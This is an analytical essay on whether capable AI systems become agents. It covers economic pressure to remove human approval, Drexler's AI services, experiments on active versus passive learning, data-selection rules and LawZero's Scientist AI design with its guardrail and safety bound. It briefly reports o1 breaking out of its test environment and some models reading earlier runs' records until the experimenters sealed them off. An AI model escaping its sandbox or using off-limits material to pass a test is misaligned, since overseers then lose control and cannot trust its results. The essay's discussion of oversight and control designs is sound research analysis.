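Gwern's economic argument is based on the delay that people cause, and doesn't depend on agents being more intelligent. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a share-trading program spends half its time waiting for a human overseer, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

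The pressure to remove people grows as machines improve. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to draft an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times as fast, the whole process takes about 65 seconds, and the manager's approval takes 60 of them. Removing her would then make the process about 12 times as fast.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

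Yudkowsky adds that much software already acts without a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. This is a fair reply to Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool, though these programs have very narrow tasks.

None of this shows that a tool understands less than an agent. A chess program finds the same move whether it plays the move itself or a person plays it. The economic argument also depends on circumstances. Lawmakers can require a person's approval despite the delay, but they could not make a tool more intelligent by passing a law. Gwern acknowledges that laws and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, although he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

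### General ability without a general agent

Drexler disputes both the need for general agents and their economic appeal. He describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do particular tasks, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or driving a car. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. When no existing system can do a task someone needs done, the development services build and test one that can. AI research can speed up in the same way, with specialised tools improving other tools without any single system having to improve itself.

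A task can be limited however intelligent the system that does it. A program that translates a sentence doesn't need more money or running time once it has finished. Drexler argues that making such a system more efficient would remove any planning unrelated to its task. This holds if the task is limited in time and scope, but not for an open-ended instruction such as maximising the money in an account, which Drexler himself cites as dangerous.

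He also points out that a machine doesn't have to learn from its own experience. A manufacturer can collect data from 1,000 self-driving cars, train one improved program centrally, test it and send it to all of them. In a day, the cars gather as much experience as one car would in nearly three years, and none of them has to decide what would be useful to learn.

The main weakness in Drexler's proposal is that a large job needs something to divide it into limited tasks and combine the results. A person can do this, but it takes time, and if a program does it, the whole system may behave like an agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the possibility that a system made entirely of specialised tools could acquire the properties of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* holds that a system can be highly agentic even if some of its components are not. Drexler accepts that there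 is no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents, and says that researchers should study when linked services begin to act like agents.

He expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised systems, but a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. This makes general agents easier to build than he supposed, but it also supports his point that a system can know a great deal and still do one limited task at a time.

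Drexler thinks general agents would offer little practical value once good services existed. He still expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it, partly because building them is an old dream that many want to realise.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still argue that capable systems tend to become agents. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a fault that kept it from completing its task. They also argue that longer tasks require more initiative. These are good reasons to expect agency in systems that developers train to complete tasks. They apply less to a system that learns only to predict, because o1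 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

Other recent writers rely more on economic pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats Gwern's point that people want results, and contrasts a tool told to send a particular email with an agent told to make customers happier. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says it is debatable whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but that people will probably choose to build agents anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but that the most influential systems will probably be autonomous.

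On the other side, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) answers the worry that a competitive system must run searches and use tools. It puts the choices about searches and tools in a *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code that surrounds the predictor and that people can inspect.

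## What AI systems show about learning with and without choice

Researchers can test the value of choice more strictly in machines than in people, because they can copy a learner, give the copy the same data the original saw, and change nothing else. Few published experiments do this. In most published experiments, the system that chooses its information also differs from the system it is compared with in training, data or computing budget. Who or what selects the data also matters. People chose most of the text that language models learn from, and fixed rules now select some of it. Only some systems have a policy, trained by reward, that selects what to observe next.

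### Experiments recorded in text

A language model doesn't choose the text it first learns from, but that text reflects many choices that people made. If the potter who searched for the cut-off had published her notebook, a model trained on it could learn the cut-off from her ten well-chosen temperatures instead of three thousand random ones.

It is less obvious that a model could learn from such records how to run its own experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the others, then used what it found to make one chosen variable as high as possible. The learner was trained only to predict the expert's actions. In every training round, D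 had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in rounds where E depended most strongly on D.

The learner earned close to the highest possible reward in these rounds. A shortcut, such as repeating whichever setting had produced the highest value of E, would have done fairly well, but the learner's actions matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched any shortcut the researchers tried. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that round. The learner learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in its training.

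Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict the next word. Its task was to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, by making an object stand out in one of these respects and then picking it up. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could still identify the third feature when that was the correct answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

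These results depend on the design of the experiments. The training data showed an expert experimenting, and the learner could intervene once training was over. In a follow-up test, observing alone at that stage was not enough. The causal systems were small and had no loops, and setting each variable in turn is an easy routine to copy. Even so, the experiments refute the claim that a passively trained system can learn only correlations. They don't show that passive training is as good as practice, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with some active training to experiment more reliably. The learner also made its own choices during the test, so the results show that a system can learn *how* to choose without having chosen anything, but not that it can then do without choosing.

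According to Gwern, imitation is weak because an imitator has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. These small systems hardly expose that weakness, but *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes it in language models that learn to act from expert demonstrations.

### Two learners with the same data

The cleanest test of choice comes from Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that builds a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The program then trains its policy on sequences of events that the world model imagines. The researchers compared three versions on 31 simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run:

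- The Active learner acted and learned from the results.
- The Tandem learner received the Active learner's data, batch by batch and in the same order. It differed only in the random numbers its network started with.
- The Passive learner could draw on the Active learner's entire record from the beginning.

The Tandem learner is the machine equivalent of a yoked partner in the experiments on people. It usually did worse than the Active learner, and the Passive learner often did too. In a simple maze, only the Active learner reached the goal. The places along its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with 37 times for the places where the Tandem learner went.

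Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the mistakes each learner makes. Any world model is wrong about some actions, and a policy trained on imagined events drifts towards actions whose rewards the model overestimates. When the Active learner tries one of these actions, it gets data about that mistake. The Tandem learner starts from different random numbers and so makes different mistakes, which its data don't correct. Similarly, people who received someone else's examples of television antennas gained little from them, perhaps because the examples tested another person's guess.

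The explanation isn't complete. When the researchers gave the Tandem learner an exact copy of the Active learner's world model at every step, it still did much worse than the Active learner on some tasks, though barely worse on others. Its policy must therefore have gone wrong in ways that a shared world model couldn't prevent.

Better data made up for much of the lack of choice. In one experiment, the Active learner was rewarded for visiting places where several models' predictions differed, whether or not that helped with the task. Passive learners trained on the resulting data generally did better at the task than the learner that had gathered it. On two difficult tasks, though, data from pure exploration led to far worse results than data gathered in pursuit of the task. Passive learners also did worse when trained on only the second half of the Active learner's record, after it had become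 skilled, than when trained on the whole record.

Passive learners largely caught up when just 10% or so of their data came from their own actions. A variant that gathered its own data only when its world model performed unusually badly needed about 6% on average.

This is strong evidence that a learner that will act needs some data about the situations its own actions lead to, but much weaker evidence that a learner has to choose its data to understand something. Chen and colleagues note that image classifiers trained on the same data from different starting points usually perform about equally well. The Tandem learner did badly because its policy led it into situations that its data didn't cover. A system that only answered questions would not lead itself into such situations, although people could have much the same effect by asking it about situations unlike any in its data.

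### Choosing training examples by rule

A program can also select a learner's training data by a fixed rule. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example, RHO-LOSS, for use when there are more labelled examples than there is time to train on. At each step, the program draws a large batch at random, scores every example in it and trains the learner only on the highest-scoring ones.

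The score is the model's present loss on an example minus the loss of a small second model, which has trained only on a separate, held-out set. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gives to the example's label. Suppose that the examples are photographs of clothes:

| Photograph | Main model's probability for the label | Small model's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
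| T-shirt that the model has already learned | 95% | 91% | −0.04 |
| Dress wrongly labelled "jacket" | 2% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| Raincoat that the model has yet to learn | 20% | 70% | 1.25 |

RHO-LOSS chooses the raincoat because the small model's success shows that recognising it can be learned. Simply picking the photograph with the highest loss would select the mislabelled dress instead.

Probability theory justifies the subtraction. Ideally, the program would pick the example that most improved the model's predictions on the held-out set, but finding it would require training on every candidate separately. By Bayes' rule, one label helps to predict the held-out labels as much as they help to predict it. The program can use the small model to estimate how much the held-out labels help, which takes little computation. Because it estimates what training on each example would achieve and picks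 the best, the program is an agent in a very narrow sense, and its only goal is to make fewer errors on a fixed set of photographs.

On a million photographs of clothes from the web, RHO-LOSS reached the same accuracy as random selection in 18 times fewer training steps, but each step took more computing. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so a program that scores ten examples for every one it trains on uses 3.3 times as much computing for scoring as for training. Cutting the steps 18-fold would then cut computing about fourfold, not counting the small model. Mindermann and colleagues suggest having spare machines do the scoring in parallel, which saves time even where it doesn't save computing.

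*No Train No Gain* (2023) retested the rule on language models and counted the scoring as part of the training budget. The gains from such methods then largely disappeared, according to *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026).

### Whether such rules save computing at scale

The rules that most clearly reduce computing select the text once, before training starts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from standard tests, then keeps the top tenth. Across more than 500 models of different sizes, this selection reached a given score with less than half the computing needed with a strong existing selection, and about a fifth of that needed with unfiltered text. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that another such rule reduced computing by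 average factors of 1.27 to 2.42. In the 2025 study, the best share of text to keep grew with model size. Small models did best with about the top 3%, and the trend suggests that much larger ones would do best with about 30%.

Rules that keep adapting to the model should do better still, since a page is less useful once the model has learned what is on it. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, report that such a rule cut the computing needed to train one model by a factor of eight, while the selection added only 4.7%. Fan and Jaggi found no saving in their own comparison, which used a smaller model. Training on random text took 28.8 hours on a graphics processor and ended with a loss of 3.52 on the target questions (lower is better). With similar processor time, OPUS reached only 3.63, having spent much of that time examining text that it then discarded.

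DAiSy, Fan and Jaggi's own method, avoids this extra computation. Training the model on a document also shows, with little added computation, how much that document helped with the target questions. DAiSy fits a simple formula to these results to predict how useful other documents will be, so the model never has to process the rejected ones. DAiSy needed between 33 and 43 hours, depending on how many documents it considered, and its lowest final loss was 3.04. Fan and Jaggi were comparing OPUS with their own method, so OPUS may do better when others run it.

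Their results also give a rough idea of how much adapting adds to a fixed rule. The table shows average scores on eight tests when each rule had 64 times as much text to choose from as it could use:

| Selection | Model with 124 million adjustable numbers | Model with 720 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Fixed rule, based on similarity to the target | 46.4% | 51.8% |
| DAiSy, which adapts during training | 48.5% | 54.1% |

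For both models, the fixed rule accounts for more than half of DAiSy's gain over random selection. The rest can't all come from adapting, because DAiSy also scores documents differently, by their effect on the model instead of their similarity to the target.

Most of these gains come from knowing what the model is for. When DAiSy's target was a set of high-quality educational pages, the smaller model's loss on such pages fell from 2.86 to 2.54, but its loss on ordinary web pages rose from 2.89 to 3.17. When the target was a sample of ordinary web pages, selected text worked no better than random text. The rules therefore help a model learn what its developers want it to know, but there is little sign here that they help it learn more overall.

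A rule can also optimize for its target in ways the developers didn't intend. When its target was divided evenly among six languages, DAiSy took about 80% of its text from Chinese, and the model got worse at the other five. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a similar danger in training a model with 120 billion adjustable numbers. The team used OPUS with a mostly English target. They expected it to discard text in Indian languages, which made up only 4% of the collection, so they put that text where OPUS could not reject it.

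Selecting data still takes considerable computing in some systems. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), it took about 42% of the total. That may be worthwhile if developers can reuse the selection for many models. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, concludes that selection methods that need little computing are better when developers can't reuse the selection.

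Gwern expected that the best selectors would eventually learn their policies from rewards, but none of these did. Fan and Jaggi mention an earlier method that did, which they left out of their comparison along with similar methods because running them on language models would have taken too much computing. For now, simple rules have the advantage of being practical to run, and Gwern's prediction remains largely untested at this scale.

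### Asking questions and looking things up

After training, a system can still choose what to ask. In BED-LLM, a method that Deepro Choudhury and colleagues published in 2025, a language model suggests questions in a guessing game. A fixed rule then picks the question with the highest expected information gain, estimated from the model's own predictions of the answers. The researchers report that the model guessed substantially better this way than when it was simply told to ask questions. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of choosing better questions, although BED-LLM also does more computing before each one.

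A system that can search also has to decide whether a search is worthwhile. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for this decision called the Theory of Agent. The model estimates the chance that it can complete the task by reasoning alone. It keeps reasoning if that chance meets a threshold, and otherwise uses a tool such as a search engine. It repeats the estimate as it learns more. On this account, a model that overestimates its ability will make up answers, and one that underestimates it will run needless searches.

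How confident a model should be before it answers without searching depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose that a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer earns none, each search takes away 1 point, and the model is right 95% of the time after searching. Searching then has an expected value of 8.5 points, so the model should search if its chance of being right without searching is below 85%. If a right answer earns 100 points, as it might for a question about a dangerous drug, the model should search if that chance is below 94%.

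Wang, Qian and colleagues go further and argue that a model should use outside tools only when it can't manage reliably without them. This seems too strict. A model might multiply long numbers correctly 97% of the time, but a calculator is faster and more accurate. They say that a model which hands over tasks it could do itself will not get better at them. That is a reason for restraint while a model is still learning from its experience, but a model whose training has finished loses nothing by using the calculator. Theirs is also a position paper, so it doesn't test the claim experimentally.

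Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to decide whether to search. Search-R1, a 2025 system that Wang, Qian and colleagues discuss, learned in this way to combine reasoning with using a search engine. They warn that a model rewarded only for correct answers may keep searching wastefully, because it gets the same reward after one search as after ten. Some newer methods therefore reduce the reward for unnecessary searches.

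If a model trained in this way does better than one that is only told to search, it could be searching better or using the results better, since the training improves both. To separate these effects, researchers could give the pages it chose to a second model with the same amount of training. If the second model answered equally well, the pages would explain the improvement, and it wouldn't matter which model had chosen them.

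### Worlds whose rules a system has to discover

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a system has to play unfamiliar games without instructions. It can discover each game's rules and aim only by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures from April. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

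The foundation published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that pass each observation to the model and carry out its moves. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, so it is the one to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what a model keeps in its context as its history grows.

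A game can take many moves, and a model that loses track of what it has tried will have trouble deciding what to try next. The harness can therefore affect how well a model explores, even though the model still picks the moves. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues found similar evidence in an older experiment, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), in which language models chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Only one set-up produced satisfactory exploration, and it used a separate program to summarise the results so far.

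The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that newer models are far better at finding out how an unfamiliar game works. It doesn't show how much they gain from choosing their own moves, because every system that takes the test chooses its own moves, and the March and September models differ in many other ways. For a comparison, researchers could show another model a full record of Astra's games without letting it play, then test whether it understood the rules as well as Astra did.

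In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British government research funder ARIA, set a more scientific version of this task. They built five simulated worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering a textbook. Their system, Albert, uses the same language model in several roles. One role explores the world at the start. Then a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" chooses which to pursue, and a "Technician" carries out the experiment. These three steps repeat until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

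Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three rules in any of the other worlds with either model. These scores somewhat overstate how well it did, because the researchers counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalize false rules. Still, models from the previous year scored much lower.

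In early runs, some models tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments. This was a sensible way to learn the rules, since old records are useful evidence. But it defeated the purpose of the test, so Rowstron and Chadha had to seal each run off from the others.

Their second task was to find a good alloy by adjusting the amounts of 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the final score. The researchers also let the models write their own programs or keep general advice from earlier runs, but these additions alone helped surprisingly little. The models differed most in how they searched. When they could write programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and found the best materials, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35 and stopped at slightly worse ones. Gemini's programs often required so much computation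 that they ran out of time or memory.

For comparison, Rowstron and Chadha included a conventional search program that they wrote with a coding tool. It doesn't isolate the value of the models' choices, because they already understood the problem when they wrote it. The experiments also had no condition in which Albert received results it hadn't chosen. Such a condition would be easy to add because Albert's roles are separate. Researchers could replace the Director with a random draw from the Theorist's proposals and count how many rules Albert still found.

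## Designs that keep prediction apart from goals

Albert uses one language model for every role, so the same network estimates which theory is likely and chooses what to test next. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want to give these jobs to separate parts. In their design, *Scientist AI*, the part that estimates what is true has no goal for what happens, and people or human-readable code make any choice that needs one.

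### The parts of the design

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. A world model would write causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. They planned to start by fine-tuning an existing language model as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. They then planned to train a new system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals.

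The 2026 papers keep the long-term aim but divide the work differently. Fornasiere and colleagues describe an estimator that gives probabilities and a generator that produces hypotheses. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, these become the *Predictor* and the *Explainer*, and a scaffold calls them and selects what to release.

Before training, software marks every record as an observation or a claim. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as observations. Nearly everything else is a claim, stored with its source and date. The record "a clinic's website stated in 2025 that the operation relieves knee pain" is true even if the operation is useless. The Predictor has to estimate whether the operation works.

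For example, suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that the operation works. If it does work, 90% of the clinics that sell it will say so, and if it doesn't, 80% still will. One clinic's claim should raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Suppose instead that the claim comes from a rheumatologist who would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Then the estimate should rise from 50% to 80%. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat it, whereas the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who say it.

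The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions by the rules of probability. These assumptions favour short theories by halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers.

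Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set limit. If the limit is a 50% rise, the scaffold will withhold an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%.

### Choosing what to think about

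The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from the Explainer. If the question is whether the operation would help the woman with the bad knee, the Explainer might propose the statement "the torn cartilage is causing her pain". The Predictor then estimates how likely the statement is to be true, and how likely the operation is to help if it is true and if it is false. If there is a 30% chance that the cartilage is the cause, and the operation helps 90% of patients whose pain has that cause and 10% of others, the answer is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results.

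When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. Otherwise, the Predictor could learn to forecast what people say without estimating whether they are right.

The Explainer chooses what to think about, as the woman did when she reread a puzzling sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues say it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the estimator judges them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source.

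They would be right if the Predictor were perfect, because perfectly consistent probabilities would give 34% whichever statements the Explainer chose. A real network's probabilities will be less consistent. If it gave 45% after considering the patient's age instead of the cause of her pain, an Explainer that always brought up age would make the operation look better than it should. Training penalises such inconsistencies, and developers could measure what remains by asking the Predictor the same question by way of different statements.

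### Training that ignores consequences

A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. Suppose two versions of the Predictor explain past hospital admissions equally well, but publishing one version's forecasts would shorten queues. A consequence-invariant process must not prefer that version. It also must not select whichever version proves more accurate after release, because a forecaster could become more accurate by making the world more predictable.

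The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It could learn that publishing a certain forecast would cause a panic, even though training never rewarded it for causing or preventing one. If the panic happened, developers could add it to later training data like any other record.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also states the property mathematically. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election and nothing in the past distinguishes their chances. If someone swapped their names in every possible future, a neutral training process would treat each version of the Predictor exactly as it had treated its counterpart before the swap. A process that favoured versions whose forecasts helped the first candidate would fail this test. The test only covers futures that the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable,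 and real outcomes often aren't. Bengio and his co-authors add that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, so developers would have to build it into the training procedure.

People could also break the rule without changing any training code. A company that trained ten Predictors and kept the one whose customers renewed their subscriptions most often would be selecting for consequences. An auditor could catch one company doing this, but it would be harder to prevent the same selection across a market, where companies with less popular Predictors go out of business.

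### Oracles that score only when nobody reads the answer

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an earlier way to cut the link between a prediction and its effects, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that it may be a cunning agent that wants a high score, and they arrange the scoring so that it gains nothing by manipulating people. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

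1. The oracle answers a question, such as what copper will cost next month.
2. A random draw occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it.
3. If the draw erases the answer, a machine later compares a hidden copy with the actual price and gives the oracle a score.
4. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets the same fixed score whatever it said.

The answer affects the oracle's score only when nobody reads it, so the oracle does best by predicting what the price would be if nobody read the answer. This works if the oracle optimizes only its score on the present question and can't interfere with the draw that decides whether the answer is read.

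A forecast for such a world is sometimes what people need. A factory manager, for example, would want to know what will go wrong if nobody gets a warning. But the forecast doesn't cover what will happen if she follows the oracle's advice. Scoring is also slow. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores. Choosing experiments would be harder still, because a machine would have to run the recommended experiment and score the recommendation without anyone seeing it.

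Fornasiere and colleagues draw on this work to deal with predictions that change what they predict. During training, they would ask the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer, and repeat this for different answers. They say that making sure the replies are accurate remains an open problem.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's method would work even if the oracle had goals, as long as it cared only about its score. LawZero instead wants to prevent the Predictor from acquiring goals. This would let the Predictor answer a wider range of questions but leave less protection if the training failed. Developers could use both methods, and the 2025 proposal already includes asking the system to assume that its output will be deleted immediately.

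### What the safety bound shows

A neutral training process could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

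The theorem starts from the networks that developers might get by setting their internal numbers at random. It sorts these networks into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. Training favours some networks over others, so it can increase the dangerous fraction within a band, but by a factor of at most *C*. The probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R* at every step. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

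The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The difficult question is whether *R* and *C* are small, and there is no practical way to calculate either. Bengio and his co-authors expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards the dangerous networks. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes.

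Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of networks made each of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and his co-authors offer this as a rough illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

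But the mistakes could easily have a common cause. If 1% of networks had wrongly learned that it is harmless for people to depend on a chatbot, that one error might produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous fraction would be 1%. Neural networks are useful largely because they generalize from one case to similar ones, and their mistakes generalize too. The argument for a tiny *R* is therefore much weaker for harms that could follow from one general error.

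The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would actually happen, so a Predictor that missed a hazard would count as safe if the data gave no hint of it. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or several Predictors working together. Researchers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

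### Two theories and two tests

In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write that when such a system's data don't show which of two theories is right, it would average over both and would not seek an experiment to tell them apart. It has no drive to resolve its uncertainty by intervening in the world, and they say that a user would have no way to give it one.

Suppose workers at a factory develop a rash, and an infection and an allergy are equally likely explanations. Doctors could try an antibiotic or a soothing cream on one patient:

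| | Antibiotic | Cream |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rash clears if it is an infection | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that it clears if it is an allergy | 10% | 40% |
| Average over both theories | 50% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the result | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty if the doctors already knew the cause | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain about the cause | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

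If the Predictor is asked only whether the rash will clear, it gives a 50% chance for both treatments, although the antibiotic would provide about 18 times as much information about the cause. If the rash clears, the probability of an infection rises to 90% after the antibiotic but only to 60% after the cream. Using the cream alone, the doctors would have to treat about 25 patients on average to become at least 90% sure of either explanation.

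The Predictor can supply everything needed to see the difference if someone asks it for five probabilities: the probability of an infection, and the probability that each treatment works under each theory. A doctor or a short program can do the remaining arithmetic, so the Predictor doesn't have to prefer knowing the cause to not knowing it.

Bengio and colleagues had already proposed something similar on a larger scale in 2025. There are too many possible experiments to check them all, so they would train a network to estimate any experiment's information gain. For each training example, the system would propose an experiment, pick a theory in proportion to its probability and simulate the result it predicts. A second network would then learn to suggest experiments, favouring those with larger estimated gains. People would carry out or simulate the experiments, and a guardrail would reject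 dangerous or unethical ones.

This proposal is compatible with the overview's description of a system that seeks no experiments. That description applies to the Predictor, which would have no preference about whether anyone ran a test. The proposal concerns the network that suggests experiments, which would have such a preference because its training would favour informative ones.

### LawZero's answer on gathering information

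An appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers the objection that a system without agency would perform worse than one that ran experiments and used tools. Bengio and his co-authors let the scaffold or people choose which experiments to run and which tools to use, so the Predictor only estimates probabilities.

These designs allow the system to use a tool only if doing so reduces the error in the Predictor's answer to the current question. The Predictor may receive the result only as context for a question, and using the tool must not train the Predictor to steer the world. Software must mark any new document as an observation or a claim before the Predictor receives it. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its success should be measured by how well the Predictor's answers fit the training target, not by what happens in the world as a result.

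These conditions suit a calculator better than an experiment. The error they refer to is the gap between the Predictor's answer and the ideal answer *given its data*. A calculation can close that gap, but the Predictor's 50% estimate for an infection may already be the ideal answer. The antibiotic test would provide new evidence, which would change the ideal answer. Read strictly, the conditions therefore exclude the observations that matter most when the existing data can't settle a question. Bengio and his co-authors probably don't intend this, since they want the scaffold to be able to gather information. They say designing a Scientist AI agent with tool use or full agentic abilities is beyond the paper's scope.

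### Whether the combined system is an agent

If a doctor reads the two information gains and orders the antibiotic, the doctor is the agent and the software is a tool. Suppose instead that the scaffold orders the test with the larger gain, gives the result to the Predictor and repeats this until one cause has a probability of 99%. If someone told this system that the antibiotic no longer worked, its estimate of the antibiotic's information gain would fall to zero and it would order the cream instead. The system chooses actions for their expected outcomes, so it is an agent with an epistemic goal, like the telescope program.

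Critics of tool AI can fairly say that LawZero has moved the agency rather than removed it, and Bengio and his co-authors agree that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. But the location of the agency still matters. The scaffold's goal is a line of code that an auditor can read, and that a hospital can change to subtract each test's cost or to allow only approved treatments. The Predictor's training doesn't reward it for getting doctors to use the antibiotic, so it doesn't encourage exaggeration of what the antibiotic would reveal. The hospital can also switch off the loop and still have a working Predictor. If a single network had been trained on rewards for results to both judge theories and choose tests, it would be hard to remove its goal and keep its knowledge.

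These advantages shrink if the scaffold searches through very many plans. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the scaffold considers ten harmful plans, the guardrail will almost certainly reject them all. If it considers 100,000, about ten will get through on average, and the scaffold may well choose one of them if they score highly on its goal. This would happen even if the Predictor were entirely honest. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with overconfident world models, in which a program looking for the best policy finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose that the Predictor stay uncertain wherever it has little data, but that helps only if it can recognise where its data are thin.

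### What the separation could cost

A Predictor trained on fixed data might be less accurate than a system that chose its own data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a good theory can be very short, so a system that looks for theories may need much less data than one that learns directly from examples. It can then use its theories to generate as many practice questions as its computing power allows. They compare this with Go, where a program that knew the rules became better than any person by playing against itself.

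The comparison shows how much a system can work out once it has the right rules. In Go the rules were given, but a scientist has to discover them, and practice questions generated from two rival theories can't show which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues say that a fairly small number of "well-chosen experiments" could in principle reveal the laws of physics, which leaves open who would choose the experiments. The 2026 case for accuracy assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of what to observe, because it requires the data, as they grow, to reveal as much about the true causes as anyone could learn from everything observable.

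The design would also be expensive, because developers would have to mark an enormous amount of text as observations and claims, then train a new Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. Using the Explainer would also increase the computing needed for each answer. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a Predictor could in principle predict as well as an ordinary language model with the same kind of network, data and computing power, but they describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't verified.

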